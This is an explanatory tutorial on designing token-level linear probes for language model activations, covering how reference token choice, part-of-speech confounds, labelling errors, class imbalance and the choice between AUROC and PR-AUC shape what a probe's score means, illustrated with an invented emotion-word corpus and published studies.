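# Class balance, reference tokens and part of speech in token-level probing

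## Token-level probes and how a comparison goes wrong

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes a long list of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. Probing is a common way to find out what information these numbers contain. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a word expresses an emotion, labels some words as having it and others as lacking it, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the model's internal numbers. If the probe also succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property.

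The method took shape around 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image classification networks and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. The comparison is apt in that fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, but a thermometer comes with a known scale, whereas a probe's scale depends on the examples the researcher supplies. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, stressed that a probing result depends on the labelled dataset as well as on the model and the classifier, and judged that the effect of the dataset's size and composition was still not well studied.

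### Tokens and activations

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text. After enough merges, the most common words become single tokens, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains in its worked examples, while rarer words stay in several pieces. The number of pieces depends on the size of the vocabulary. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, so the same word can be one token in one model and three in another.

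The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the vector at a given token and layer as the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer. This vector is the token's activation, written h, and has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B. Because attention mixes in the context, "fear" in "they fear the dark" and "fear" in "a fear of the dark" start from the same vector but have different activations a few layers later.

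Labels usually belong to words and activations belong to tokens, so researchers have to choose which token represents a word that is split into several. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, matched tokens to words by character position and used the leftmost token, on the grounds that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging over the tokens might dilute the signal. A drawback is that in a model that runs from left to right, the activation at the first token cannot depend on the tokens after it. If a tokenizer split "disheartened" after "dis", for example, the activation at "dis" would carry little information about the word's meaning.

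### How a linear probe scores a token

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a token lies. The constant b sets the point at which the score changes sign, and the probe assigns the property to tokens with a positive score. The main choice is how to pick w, and two methods are most common.

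Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and searches for the w and b that make the labels in the fitting data as probable as possible. Every labelled token affects the result. As Alain and Bengio point out, the search is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The difference of means involves no search. One averages the activations of the positive tokens (those labelled as having the property), averages the activations of the reference tokens (those without it), and subtracts:

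w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the positive mean and μ₀ the reference mean. For b, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) follows the usual convention and puts the boundary halfway between the two means, measured along w. The spread of the tokens around their means plays no part.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give the example of a model that represents whether a statement is true along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to the first. Variation in the unrelated feature then also shifts a statement's position along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this interference, so w classifies well but is no longer the truth direction. The difference of means recovers the truth direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their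 Internal Representations* (2026) describes this contrast as one between a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read off, and a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

In practice the gap is often small. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two on medical questions and found similar results in every register except one, where the difference of means did better in all four models.

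Both arguments for the difference of means require that a second feature vary independently of the probed one in the data. Marks and Tegmark assume this of truth and an unrelated feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* makes the same assumption about its second concept, and gives a balanced contrastive set as an example of data that satisfies it. Tokens taken from ordinary text generally will not satisfy it. If the positive tokens have more of the second feature on average than the reference tokens do, the difference of means will contain that feature too.

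### SAE latents

Some researchers prefer to work with the output of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs the original from the rest. Each entry in the long list is called an SAE latent. The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues applied to Llama-3-8B has 32 latents for every entry of the activation, or 131,072 in all. Researchers hope that a single latent will correspond to something a person can name. They can then either fit a probe on the latents or use one latent's strength as a ready-made score. Both methods still compare positive tokens with reference tokens, so they have the same problems. A latent that is active on most emotion words and few other tokens might be an emotion latent or an adjective latent.

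### Parts of speech

A part of speech is the grammatical class of a word in its sentence. Linguists have many schemes for this. The one that recurs in probing work is Universal Dependencies, an annotation standard meant to apply across languages, which has a fixed list of 17 tags. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open class | adjective, adverb, interjection, noun, proper noun, verb |
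| Closed class | adposition (such as a preposition), auxiliary, coordinating conjunction, determiner, numeral, particle, pronoun, subordinating conjunction |
| Other | punctuation, symbol, and X for whatever fits nowhere else |

Open word classes, such as nouns, gain new words all the time, while closed classes, such as articles, are short lists that hardly change. English has not gained a new article in centuries. Almost all words for emotions belong to open classes, but determiners, pronouns, prepositions and punctuation make up a large part of any running text.

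Many words can be more than one part of speech. Levshina (2023) gives the example of "play", which is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Many emotion words also vary in this way ("love", "fear", "worry", "hurt"). However, context does not always decide the tag. Under the rules in Universal Dependencies' *Morphology*, a word's tag depends mainly on its typical syntactic behaviour, so "precede" remains a verb even in a sentence about how somebody pronounced it.

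### Why good predictions do not settle what a probe detects

A probe is meant to detect a target category, such as emotion words. A confound is any other attribute that differs between the positive and reference tokens and could produce the result by itself. For emotion words, part of speech is an obvious candidate. Length, frequency and position in the sentence are others.

High accuracy does not rule out confounds in a probe, as Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 for tokens in the target category and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for tokens with the confounding attribute and 0 for the rest. One probe gives each token the score T, and another gives it T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the target category is emotion words, the confounding attribute is being an adjective, and α is 0.5. The second probe then gives an emotion adjective 1.5, an emotion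 noun 1, an ordinary adjective 0.5 and an ordinary noun 0. Every emotion word still scores above every other word. Both probes are therefore perfect by any measure that depends only on ranking, and more test data of the same kind will not distinguish them, even though the second responds to grammar as well as emotion.

The argument shows only that such a probe is possible, but in Klein's experiments ordinary fitting produced them. One experiment used restaurant reviews. The target was the customer's opinion of the service, the confound was their opinion of the food, and the two agreed in 90% of the fitting data. Among probes on one model that were statistically equivalent in predicting the service label, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe.

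The problem is worse when the confound and the target category coincide completely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case, in which the true answer and the answer prescribed to the model were the same on trials with an ally and opposite on trials with a rival. On the ally trials the two sets of labels are identical, so fitting a probe for truth is the same computation as fitting one for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on the ally trials ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, while probes fitted on a mixture of both kinds ranked them correctly. The activations had contained the information about truth throughout, but the ally trials could not distinguish it from information about the prescribed answer.

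Part of the remedy is to compare a probe with a baseline other than chance. *How Language Models Choose Sides* fitted a second classifier to surface information about each example, without any activations, and used its result as the baseline. The paper's best probe reached 0.97, which was 17 points above that baseline. For emotion words, the corresponding baseline is the score of a classifier given only each token's part of speech.

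Even with perfectly chosen reference tokens, a probe may find information in an activation that the model does not use. Belinkov describes experiments that removed properties, including part of speech, from a model's representations and measured how much its predictions worsened. Properties that probes recovered easily did not always matter much to the predictions.

### An invented corpus

This example uses made-up round figures. A corpus has 100,000 tokens, each a whole word or punctuation mark, and 1,000 of them are emotion words. The emotion words are 60% adjectives, 30% nouns and 10% verbs. The other 99,000 tokens, the reference tokens, are 7% adjectives, 18% nouns, 11% verbs and 64% everything else, including determiners and punctuation. The last column of the table gives the expected mix after randomly discarding all but 1,000 reference tokens.

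| | Emotion words | All other tokens | Random 1,000 of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 600 | 6,930 | 70 |
| Nouns | 300 | 17,820 | 180 |
| Verbs | 100 | 10,890 | 110 |
| Everything else | 0 | 63,360 | 640 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |

The other tokens outnumber the emotion words 99 to 1. The two groups also differ in grammatical mix and in the property itself, which is the only difference the researcher cares about. The imbalance in number is the easiest to see and to fix, so a researcher may fix it and stop there. But fixing it does not change the grammatical mix, and the proportions in the last column are the same as in the one before it. The emotion words still contain more than eight times as many adjectives as the reference tokens, and 640 of the 1,000 reference tokens still come from classes that contain no emotion words.

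A little algebra shows where the grammar ends up. Assume that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that applies to the token. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write out this assumption as one form of the linear representation hypothesis, and argue that it is too simple to capture structure such as word order, but it will do for a rough calculation. Let e be the vector for emotion, and let a, n, v and o be the vectors for adjectives, nouns, verbs and everything else. If the two sets are alike in all other respects, the difference of means is

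w = e + 0.53a + 0.12n − 0.01v − 0.64o

Each grammatical coefficient is a share among the emotion words minus a share among the reference tokens, for example 0.60 − 0.07 for adjectives. The class sizes, 1,000 and 99,000, don't enter the formula. Random discarding doesn't change the expected shares, so on average w stays the same, with a large component towards adjectives and another away from determiners and commas. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but nothing in its objective favours ignoring grammar as long as grammar helps to predict the labels.

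The calculation also assumes that emotion has the same vector e in every part of speech, which may be false. If emotion adjectives, nouns and verbs each had their own vector, the e in the formula would be an average of the three, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A strong effect among adjectives could then be mistaken for an effect in emotion words generally, even if verbs showed none. Equal class sizes would not prevent this either, because the weights depend only on the emotion words.

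## Choosing positive tokens and reference tokens

The difference of means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, depends on the reference tokens as much as on the positive ones. If a researcher keeps the same emotion words but changes the reference tokens, μ₀ changes and so does w. The weights learned by logistic regression also depend on the reference tokens. A probe therefore always tests for the difference between emotion words and a particular set of other words, and a good score has to be interpreted relative to that set.

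*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) illustrates this choice with its method for finding directions in image networks. An analyst gathers examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a second set, such as random photos, then fits a linear classifier to separate them. The resulting direction runs from photos in general towards stripes. If the second set held photos of spotted objects, the direction would instead run from spots towards stripes.

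### Five reference sets

**All other tokens.** In the invented corpus above, this choice gave a direction with a large component towards adjectives and another away from determiners and punctuation. A good score means that something distinguishes emotion words from the rest of the text. That is enough if the probe is meant to find emotion words in running text, which also contains determiners and punctuation, but it is weak evidence that the model represents emotion.

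Redrawing the reference tokens guards against a result that comes from one lucky draw, but if every set comes from the same pool of text, every fitted direction will contain the same grammatical component. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) pairs one positive set with 30 different random sets and tests whether the model responds to the 30 resulting directions differently from directions fitted between two random sets. Using more random examples also makes the fitted direction depend less on the draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

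**Tokens from the same documents.** Suppose 80% of the emotion words come from diaries and 20% from news, while 10% of the reference tokens come from diaries and 90% from news. The difference of means then includes the diary vector minus the news vector, scaled by 0.7. Taking reference tokens only from documents that contain emotion words reduces this term. Removing it requires each document to supply the same share of the reference tokens as of the emotion words. Otherwise, a long news report with one emotion word could contribute hundreds of reference tokens. With matched shares, a good score means that emotion words differ from the words around them, though the difference may still be mainly grammatical.

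**Tokens of the same part of speech.** A feature that is constant across two classes can't help a classifier tell them apart. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) uses this principle to build language-model training data in which a feature such as tense gives no clue to the answer, and it applies equally well to a probe's data. If a researcher compares emotion adjectives with other adjectives, the adjective vector cancels. A good score then means that emotion adjectives differ from other adjectives, but it isn't evidence about nouns or verbs. The two classes still differ in other ways. Emotion adjectives usually describe people and come in degrees ("very sad"), while other adjectives include "wooden" and "annual", so a probe for words that describe people could also score well.

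**Words of a sibling category.** Food adjectives such as "salty" and "crisp" come in degrees too, and often express an opinion. If f is the vector for food, then comparing emotion adjectives with food adjectives gives

w = e − f

plus any remaining differences. The trouble is that f can do all the work. If the model had a food vector and no emotion vector at all, the probe would still separate the two sets, because one of them is about food. A second sibling category exposes this. A probe that consists only of −f gives emotion adjectives and weather adjectives the same score, so a researcher can fit the probe against food and then check whether emotion words also outscore weather words.

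Reference tokens can be **the same word in another sense or context**. "Bitter" describes an emotion in "bitter about the divorce" and a taste in "bitter coffee". Both occurrences start from the same vector, so only the context can separate them, and neither the word's identity nor its overall frequency can explain a good score. Earlier results suggest that models can distinguish senses. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) describes earlier work on BERT, a 2018 language model, in which comparing a word's activation with its nearest neighbours identified the right sense more accurately than the best published method.

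The same-word comparison covers only words with more than one use, and a word's part of speech often changes with its sense. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) gives the example of "Met", which is a noun in "The Met is closing soon" and elsewhere a verb. If a word such as "bitter" nearly always refers to taste in the data, a probe can do well on it by learning its usual label, so each word needs about as many emotional uses as other uses.

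In the other four comparisons, a probe can succeed just by recognising words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra checked three standard datasets for part-of-speech probing and found that a probe could label 90% to 98% of test items by memorising words, because the same word had appeared in the fitting data with only one label.

For a claim about emotion in general, the most informative design combines several of these restrictions. The reference tokens come from the same documents as the positive tokens, have the same part of speech, and include at least two sibling categories. The same-word comparison is a useful extra test for words that allow it.

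### Labelling the positive tokens

The quickest way to label tokens is with a word list. The label then depends only on the word's form, so every "afraid" counts as an emotion word, even in "I'm afraid we're closed", and a word missing from the list never counts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses such labels as a control, assigning each word's label at random so that a probe can fit them only by memorising words. Labels from a real word list follow more of a pattern, but a probe can still fit them by memorising words.

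Research on named entities (names of people, organisations, places and the like) indicates how common labelling errors can be. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) collects several sets of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences and compares each with a carefully corrected version containing 9,685 names. The percentages in the first two columns are calculated from the paper's counts. A label is correct only if both its type and its boundaries are right.

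| Who or what labelled the names | Names found | Labels that were correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 95% | Wrong type |
| Crowd workers, by majority vote | 55% | 74% | Missed name |
| Matching against lists and a knowledge base | 60% | 80% | Missed name |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 50% | Labelling something that isn't a name |

List matching missed many names, but most of what it labelled was correct. GPT-3.5 found about as many names but also labelled many ordinary nouns as names. Emotion words are a smaller and more stable set than names, so a good list should miss fewer of them. But many emotion words have other senses, so false matches may be more common.

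Newer models make better annotators. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, scored labels by F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table. On NoiseBench's training sentences, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored between 75 and 85 depending on the prompt, against 55 for GPT-3.5. With a basic prompt, the most common error was labelling something that wasn't a name, but with a prompt refined over several rounds it was choosing the wrong type. On medical texts, missed names were the most common error under every prompt they reported. A researcher therefore has to check a sample by hand to find out which kind of error a model tends to make.

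These errors carry over to models trained on the labels. When Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a smaller model on the annotations, 79% of the names it missed were at places where the annotating model had also made an error. If the annotating model is also the one under study, a probe may predict what that model classifies as emotion, which may differ from what a person would.

Human annotation is the usual standard, but it's reliable only if the category is clear. In *Why2Speak*, a study of when an AI assistant should join a group conversation, Mendi and Bent (2026) had two people sort 120 passages of a model's reasoning by the reason given for speaking, using five categories and a "none" option. The two people agreed on only 38% of the passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Each agreed more with GPT-5's labels (kappas of 0.42 and 0.53) than with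 the other person's. Mendi and Bent concluded that people couldn't apply the categories reliably. "Emotion word" is probably a clearer category, but annotators would still disagree about "numb", "tired" and "confident", so it's worth having two people label the same sample before labelling the rest.

### Missed positives among the reference tokens

An emotion word that the list misses becomes a reference token. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of classification where only some of the positives have labels, points out that an unlabelled example may be a true negative or a positive that the labelling missed. Researchers can't tell which from the data alone, so they need to make an assumption about the labelling process.

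Suppose a word list matches 700 of the 1,000 emotion words in the invented corpus and nothing else. The 300 it misses end up in the reference set with the 99,000 true reference tokens. Their share of that set, α, is 300 / 99,300, or about 0.3%. If the researcher keeps a random 700 reference tokens to match the 700 labelled emotion words, about two of them will be missed emotion words, which is still about 0.3%. Random subsampling tends to remove missed emotion words and true reference tokens in the same proportion, so it changes α only by chance.

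How much this matters depends on the score. AUROC is the probability that a random positive token scores above a random reference token, with ties counted as half. If the missed emotion words are like the listed ones, then a share α of these comparisons is between two emotion words, and each emotion word wins half the time. The rest are real comparisons. So

measured AUROC = (1 − α) × true AUROC + α/2

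This formula rearranges a correction that Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derived in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* to estimate the true value from the measured one. The next table shows the rearranged formula's results for three reference sets, assuming that the list misses 30% of emotion words in every part of speech and that the true AUROC is 0.95 for each set. The last row is limited to adjectives that describe people, with the added assumptions that there are 720 ordinary ones and that all the missed emotion adjectives describe people.

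| Reference tokens | True reference tokens | Missed emotion words | α | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other tokens | 99,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.949 |
| Other adjectives | 6,930 | 180 | 2.5% | 0.939 |
| Other adjectives that describe people | 720 | 180 | 20% | 0.860 |

Emotion words missing from the list end up among the reference tokens, which has little effect on an unmatched comparison but a large effect on a matched one. Each restriction that makes the reference tokens more like emotion words removes true reference tokens faster than it removes the missed emotion words, so their share grows. AUROC may therefore fall after matching partly because the list is incomplete, and a researcher who ignores this could wrongly conclude that the earlier result came entirely from grammar.

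Tokens wrongly labelled as positive lower the measured AUROC further. If 10% of the labelled emotion words in the last row were ordinary adjectives, the full formula by Jain and colleagues would give 0.815.

The fitted direction is less sensitive to missed positives. If the misses are random, the reference mean moves a fraction α of the way towards the positive mean. This shortens the difference of means to (1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₀) but doesn't change its direction.

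All of this assumes that the misses are random, and with a word list they rarely are. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled positives are often the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A list of emotion words will tend to include "angry" and "sad" and leave out "wistful" and "gutted". Suppose the listed words beat the missed ones 80% of the time instead of half the time, with α at 20% and a true AUROC of 0.85 for the listed words. The measured AUROC would be 0.84, and the correction would raise it to 0.925, which is too high. The direction would also shift if, for example, the list had "angry" but not "anger", because the reference set would then contain emotion nouns and w would point partly away from them.

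The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the reference tokens by hand. This gives an estimate of α and shows which emotion words are missing from the list. The sample should come from the final reference set, after any matching, because α can differ a lot between sets.

### When the two sets come from different sources

If positive tokens and reference tokens come from different sources, which is often convenient, every difference between the sources becomes a confound. For example, the emotion words might come from diaries and the reference tokens from an encyclopedia. Matching part of speech doesn't remove the confound, because activations contain information about context, and an adjective in a diary has a different context from an adjective in an encyclopedia.

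Text that models write on request raises the same issue. Anthropic listed 171 words for emotions, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experience each one, and used the model's activations on these stories to find a vector for each emotion. If a researcher compared such stories with ordinary web text, a probe could succeed by detecting fiction or the model's style. Comparing stories about fear with stories about pride, written to the same instructions, would largely avoid this.

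Mendi and Bent encountered a source confound in *Why2Speak* and checked for it. Their data consists of about 173,000 decision points in synthetic group conversations, where an assistant should either speak or stay silent. Speaking is correct at about 13% of them. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-8B, can generate reasoning before giving its decision. To test whether the decision was already present in the model's activations before the reasoning began, they fitted logistic regression probes to activations from just before and just after the reasoning.

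The "speak" examples came from reconstructed scenarios, each built around something for the assistant to correct or explain, while many of the "silent" examples came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe fitted on the mixture could do well by distinguishing the two kinds of conversation. So Mendi and Bent repeated the analysis within single families of examples, where wording and structure were much more alike. They also fitted a baseline classifier to the words of the prompt alone.

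| Within one family of examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 ± 0.053 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 ± 0.034 |
| Activations after reasoning | 0.976 ± 0.045 |

Before reasoning, the activations were only 0.033 better than a baseline using only the words of the prompt, which is less than the uncertainty in either figure. Mendi and Bent report that the mixed set had made the decision look more decodable at this stage than it was, but they give no AUROC for that set, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

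A comparison within one family could also lower scores because it is too hard or has too few examples for a probe to find anything. Two results count against this explanation here. Probes did very well on the same kind of examples after reasoning, and when Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, a probe on its activations at the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 using the words alone.

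The within-family result comes from reconstructed three-line contexts. On complete conversations, the activations before reasoning did carry a modest signal beyond the text, and a probe fitted on the short contexts performed near chance on them. Keeping both sets within one source removes the source confound, but the finding then applies only to that source until someone tests it on another.

### A procedure for building the two sets

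1. **Define the label.** Write down what counts as an emotion word, with examples of difficult cases, and decide whether the label belongs to the word or to its use in a sentence. If it belongs to the use, a word list can only suggest candidates, and a person or a model has to check each one in context. Have two people label the same sample and measure how often they agree.

2. **Exclude ambiguous tokens.** Remove tokens on which annotators disagree from both sets. Leaving them among the reference tokens would add contamination. Report how many there were, because a probe tested only on clear cases will look better than it would on ordinary text. Then label a sample of the remaining reference tokens by hand to estimate α.

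3. **Draw both sets from the same documents.** Let each document supply the same share of the positive tokens as of the reference tokens. If a document has emotion words but no suitable reference tokens, leave it out. If the positive tokens exist only in one source, look for reference tokens in that source before going elsewhere.

4. **Split by document before sampling.** Assign whole documents to the fitting set or the test set, and only then choose tokens within each. Tokens from one document share a topic and an author, and nearby tokens share much of their context, so a random split of tokens would let the probe use what it had learned about a document on other tokens from it. Merdjanovska and colleagues did this in *NoiseBench* by holding out all 66 news documents from a single day. Splitting first also lets the test set keep its natural proportions, whatever number of reference tokens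 the researcher keeps for fitting. Splitting by word type as well stops the probe from relying on words it has memorised.

5. **Record the mix of attributes in each set.** For both sets, and separately for the fitting and test data, list the shares of each part of speech, source and document type, along with word frequency, word length and position in the sentence. Do this after all exclusions and sampling, because each of those steps can change the mix. Any attribute that differs clearly between the two sets is a possible confound, and the researcher should either match the sets on it or test whether the score follows it.

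## How unequal sample sizes distort scores and fitted probes

The procedure above determines which tokens belong in each set, but not how many reference tokens to keep. In the invented corpus, a researcher could keep all 99,000, or just 1,000 to match the number of emotion words. This choice can change the same probe's score, and with logistic regression it can also change the probe itself.

### Scores at a single threshold

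Once a probe has a threshold, it classifies every token as positive or negative. Emotion words classified as positive are true positives (TP), and those classified as negative are false negatives (FN). Reference tokens classified as positive are false positives (FP), and those classified as negative are true negatives (TN).

Suppose a probe classifies 90% of the emotion words and 5% of the reference tokens as positive. On the full corpus, this gives 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 4,950 false positives and 94,050 true negatives. If the researcher keeps only a random 1,000 reference tokens, false positives drop to about 50 and true negatives to about 950. The table shows the usual scores for this probe on both sets.

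| Score | Formula | 99,000 reference tokens | 1,000 reference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and (1 − false-positive rate) | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.154 | 0.947 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.263 | 0.923 |

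Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed within one class, so they don't depend on prevalence (the share of positive tokens in the set), and neither does balanced accuracy. Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on prevalence because they combine counts from both classes.

Accuracy is the least useful of these on the full corpus. A probe that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate there, four points higher than the probe that finds 900 emotion words, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its recall and F1 are both 0. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* gives the same example of a 99% majority and lists balanced accuracy, under the name macro-accuracy, among the alternatives.

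Accuracy can also stay the same when a change in class balance lowers precision. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes a classifier that is right about 60% of the time on each class. Its precision is 0.6 on 10 positives and 10 negatives but 0.33 on 5 positives and 15 negatives, while its accuracy is 0.6 on both sets. Accuracy stays the same because the classifier has the same success rate on both classes. When the rates differ, accuracy moves towards the rate on the larger class.

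### How precision depends on prevalence

Dividing true positives by false positives gives the odds that a "yes" is correct:

precision / (1 − precision) = (positive tokens / reference tokens) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The last factor describes the probe and is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 here, while the factor before it describes the test set. With equal numbers of emotion words and other tokens, the odds that a "yes" is correct are 18 to 1, so precision is 0.95. On the full corpus the odds are 18 to 99, so precision is 0.15. If only one token in 1,000 were an emotion word, precision would be below 0.02. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the "yes" answers on the full corpus to be correct at the same recall.

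This formula converts precision measured on a balanced set into the precision to expect in ordinary text, but only if the set's reference tokens are a random sample of all non-positive tokens. If the researcher matched them to the positive tokens, they are probably harder to distinguish from positives than most tokens are, so the set's false-positive rate would overestimate the rate in ordinary text.

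The F1 that a probe can reach without skill also depends on prevalence. A probe that labels everything positive has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set and 0.02 on the full corpus. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below this baseline on the balanced set but far above it on the full corpus.

### AUROC and PR-AUC

Every score so far depends on where the researcher puts the threshold. Two common scores avoid this by summarizing performance across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability defined earlier as AUROC. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is PR-AUC.

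The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and each rate is computed within a single class. As *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* points out, the curve therefore doesn't depend on the class ratio, and random scores always give an AUROC of 0.5. The chance level of PR-AUC equals the prevalence, the share of examples that are positive. This is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.01 on the invented corpus, so a PR-AUC of 0.4 is below chance on the balanced set but far above chance on the corpus.

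A study of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model, illustrates the difference. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on activations to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In their main test set of answers from the small model SmolLM2, 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) were such onsets. They compared a network that classifies each token separately with a BERT-based sequence model that takes the activations of the whole answer as input. They also tested an earlier method that uses the language model's attention patterns.

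| Classifier | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token network | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Sequence model | 0.895 | 0.362 |
| Attention patterns | 0.931 | 0.371 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.024 |

Gupta and Buscaldi use PR-AUC as their main score because AUROC can look too optimistic when positives are rare. They emphasise that the sequence model's score of 0.362 is 15 times chance.

They don't report accuracy, but we can estimate it from their precision and recall. At its chosen threshold, the token-by-token network had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.39, which gives an accuracy of about 96.5%. The sequence model, with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.23, comes to 97.7%. Never predicting an onset would give 97.6%. By accuracy alone, the token-by-token network looks worse than never predicting an onset and the sequence model looks barely better, although both find onsets far better than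 chance.

The study also shows why PR-AUC values from sets with different prevalences aren't comparable. Tokens that continue a hallucination made up 26.6% of the same test set. The sequence model's PR-AUC was higher for these tokens (0.446) than for onsets, even though its AUROC was much lower (0.735). The PR-AUC was higher because continuation tokens were more common. Dividing by the chance level doesn't make the values comparable, since a perfect score is 41 times chance for onsets and less than 4 times chance for continuations.

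### Which area to report

PR-AUC is widely recommended when positives are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier give the usual argument for it. People see a low false-positive rate and assume that most "yes" answers are correct, which is wrong when reference tokens vastly outnumber positive ones. Precision directly measures the fraction of "yes" answers that are correct.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the general advice to prefer PR-AUC for imbalanced classes in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They show that both areas are averages over the positive examples. AUROC averages the share of negatives that score below each positive, while PR-AUC averages the precision with the threshold set at each positive's score. Swapping a positive with the negative ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more near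 the top.

Two probes can have the same AUROC but very different PR-AUCs. Suppose there are 10 emotion words (six adjectives, three nouns and a verb) and 990 reference tokens. Probe A ranks the adjectives and nouns above everything else but puts the verb below 100 reference tokens. Probe B ranks all 10 emotion words together, just below 10 reference tokens. Each probe puts 100 of the 9,900 pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.99, but A has a PR-AUC of 0.91 and B has 0.33.

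A is clearly better for getting a clean list of emotion words, but its high PR-AUC hides the one failure that matters when testing whether the model represents emotion in all parts of speech.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that most improves PR-AUC will almost always lie within the group with more positives if the other group's prevalence is low enough. One condition is that the model's probabilities are accurate for the group with fewer positives. They simulated this with groups at 5% and 1% prevalence. Repeatedly using PR-AUC to choose among small random changes to the ranking raised AUROC for the 5% group and lowered it for the 1% group, whereas using AUROC to choose raised it for both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and matched the prediction where they differed more. In the invented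 corpus, 8% of adjectives are emotion words but only 0.9% of verbs are, so a researcher who picks a layer or a penalty by PR-AUC could easily end up with a probe for emotion adjectives.

The right score depends on what the probe is for. A detector for running text needs good precision at the class's prevalence in running text, and PR-AUC at that prevalence is a sensible summary. When the probe supports a claim about what a model represents, the prevalence usually reflects only how the researcher sampled the reference tokens, so AUROC is the better default. In either case, it helps to report the prevalence, recall and false-positive rate so that readers can calculate the precision at any other prevalence.

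The choice of score can change the conclusion. In an appendix, Gupta and Buscaldi replaced their ten selected layers with ten random ones. The token-by-token network's AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854, but its PR-AUC rose from 0.330 to 0.380, so selecting layers appears to help by AUROC but hurt by PR-AUC. They tried only one random set of layers and one random seed, so these differences may be noise.

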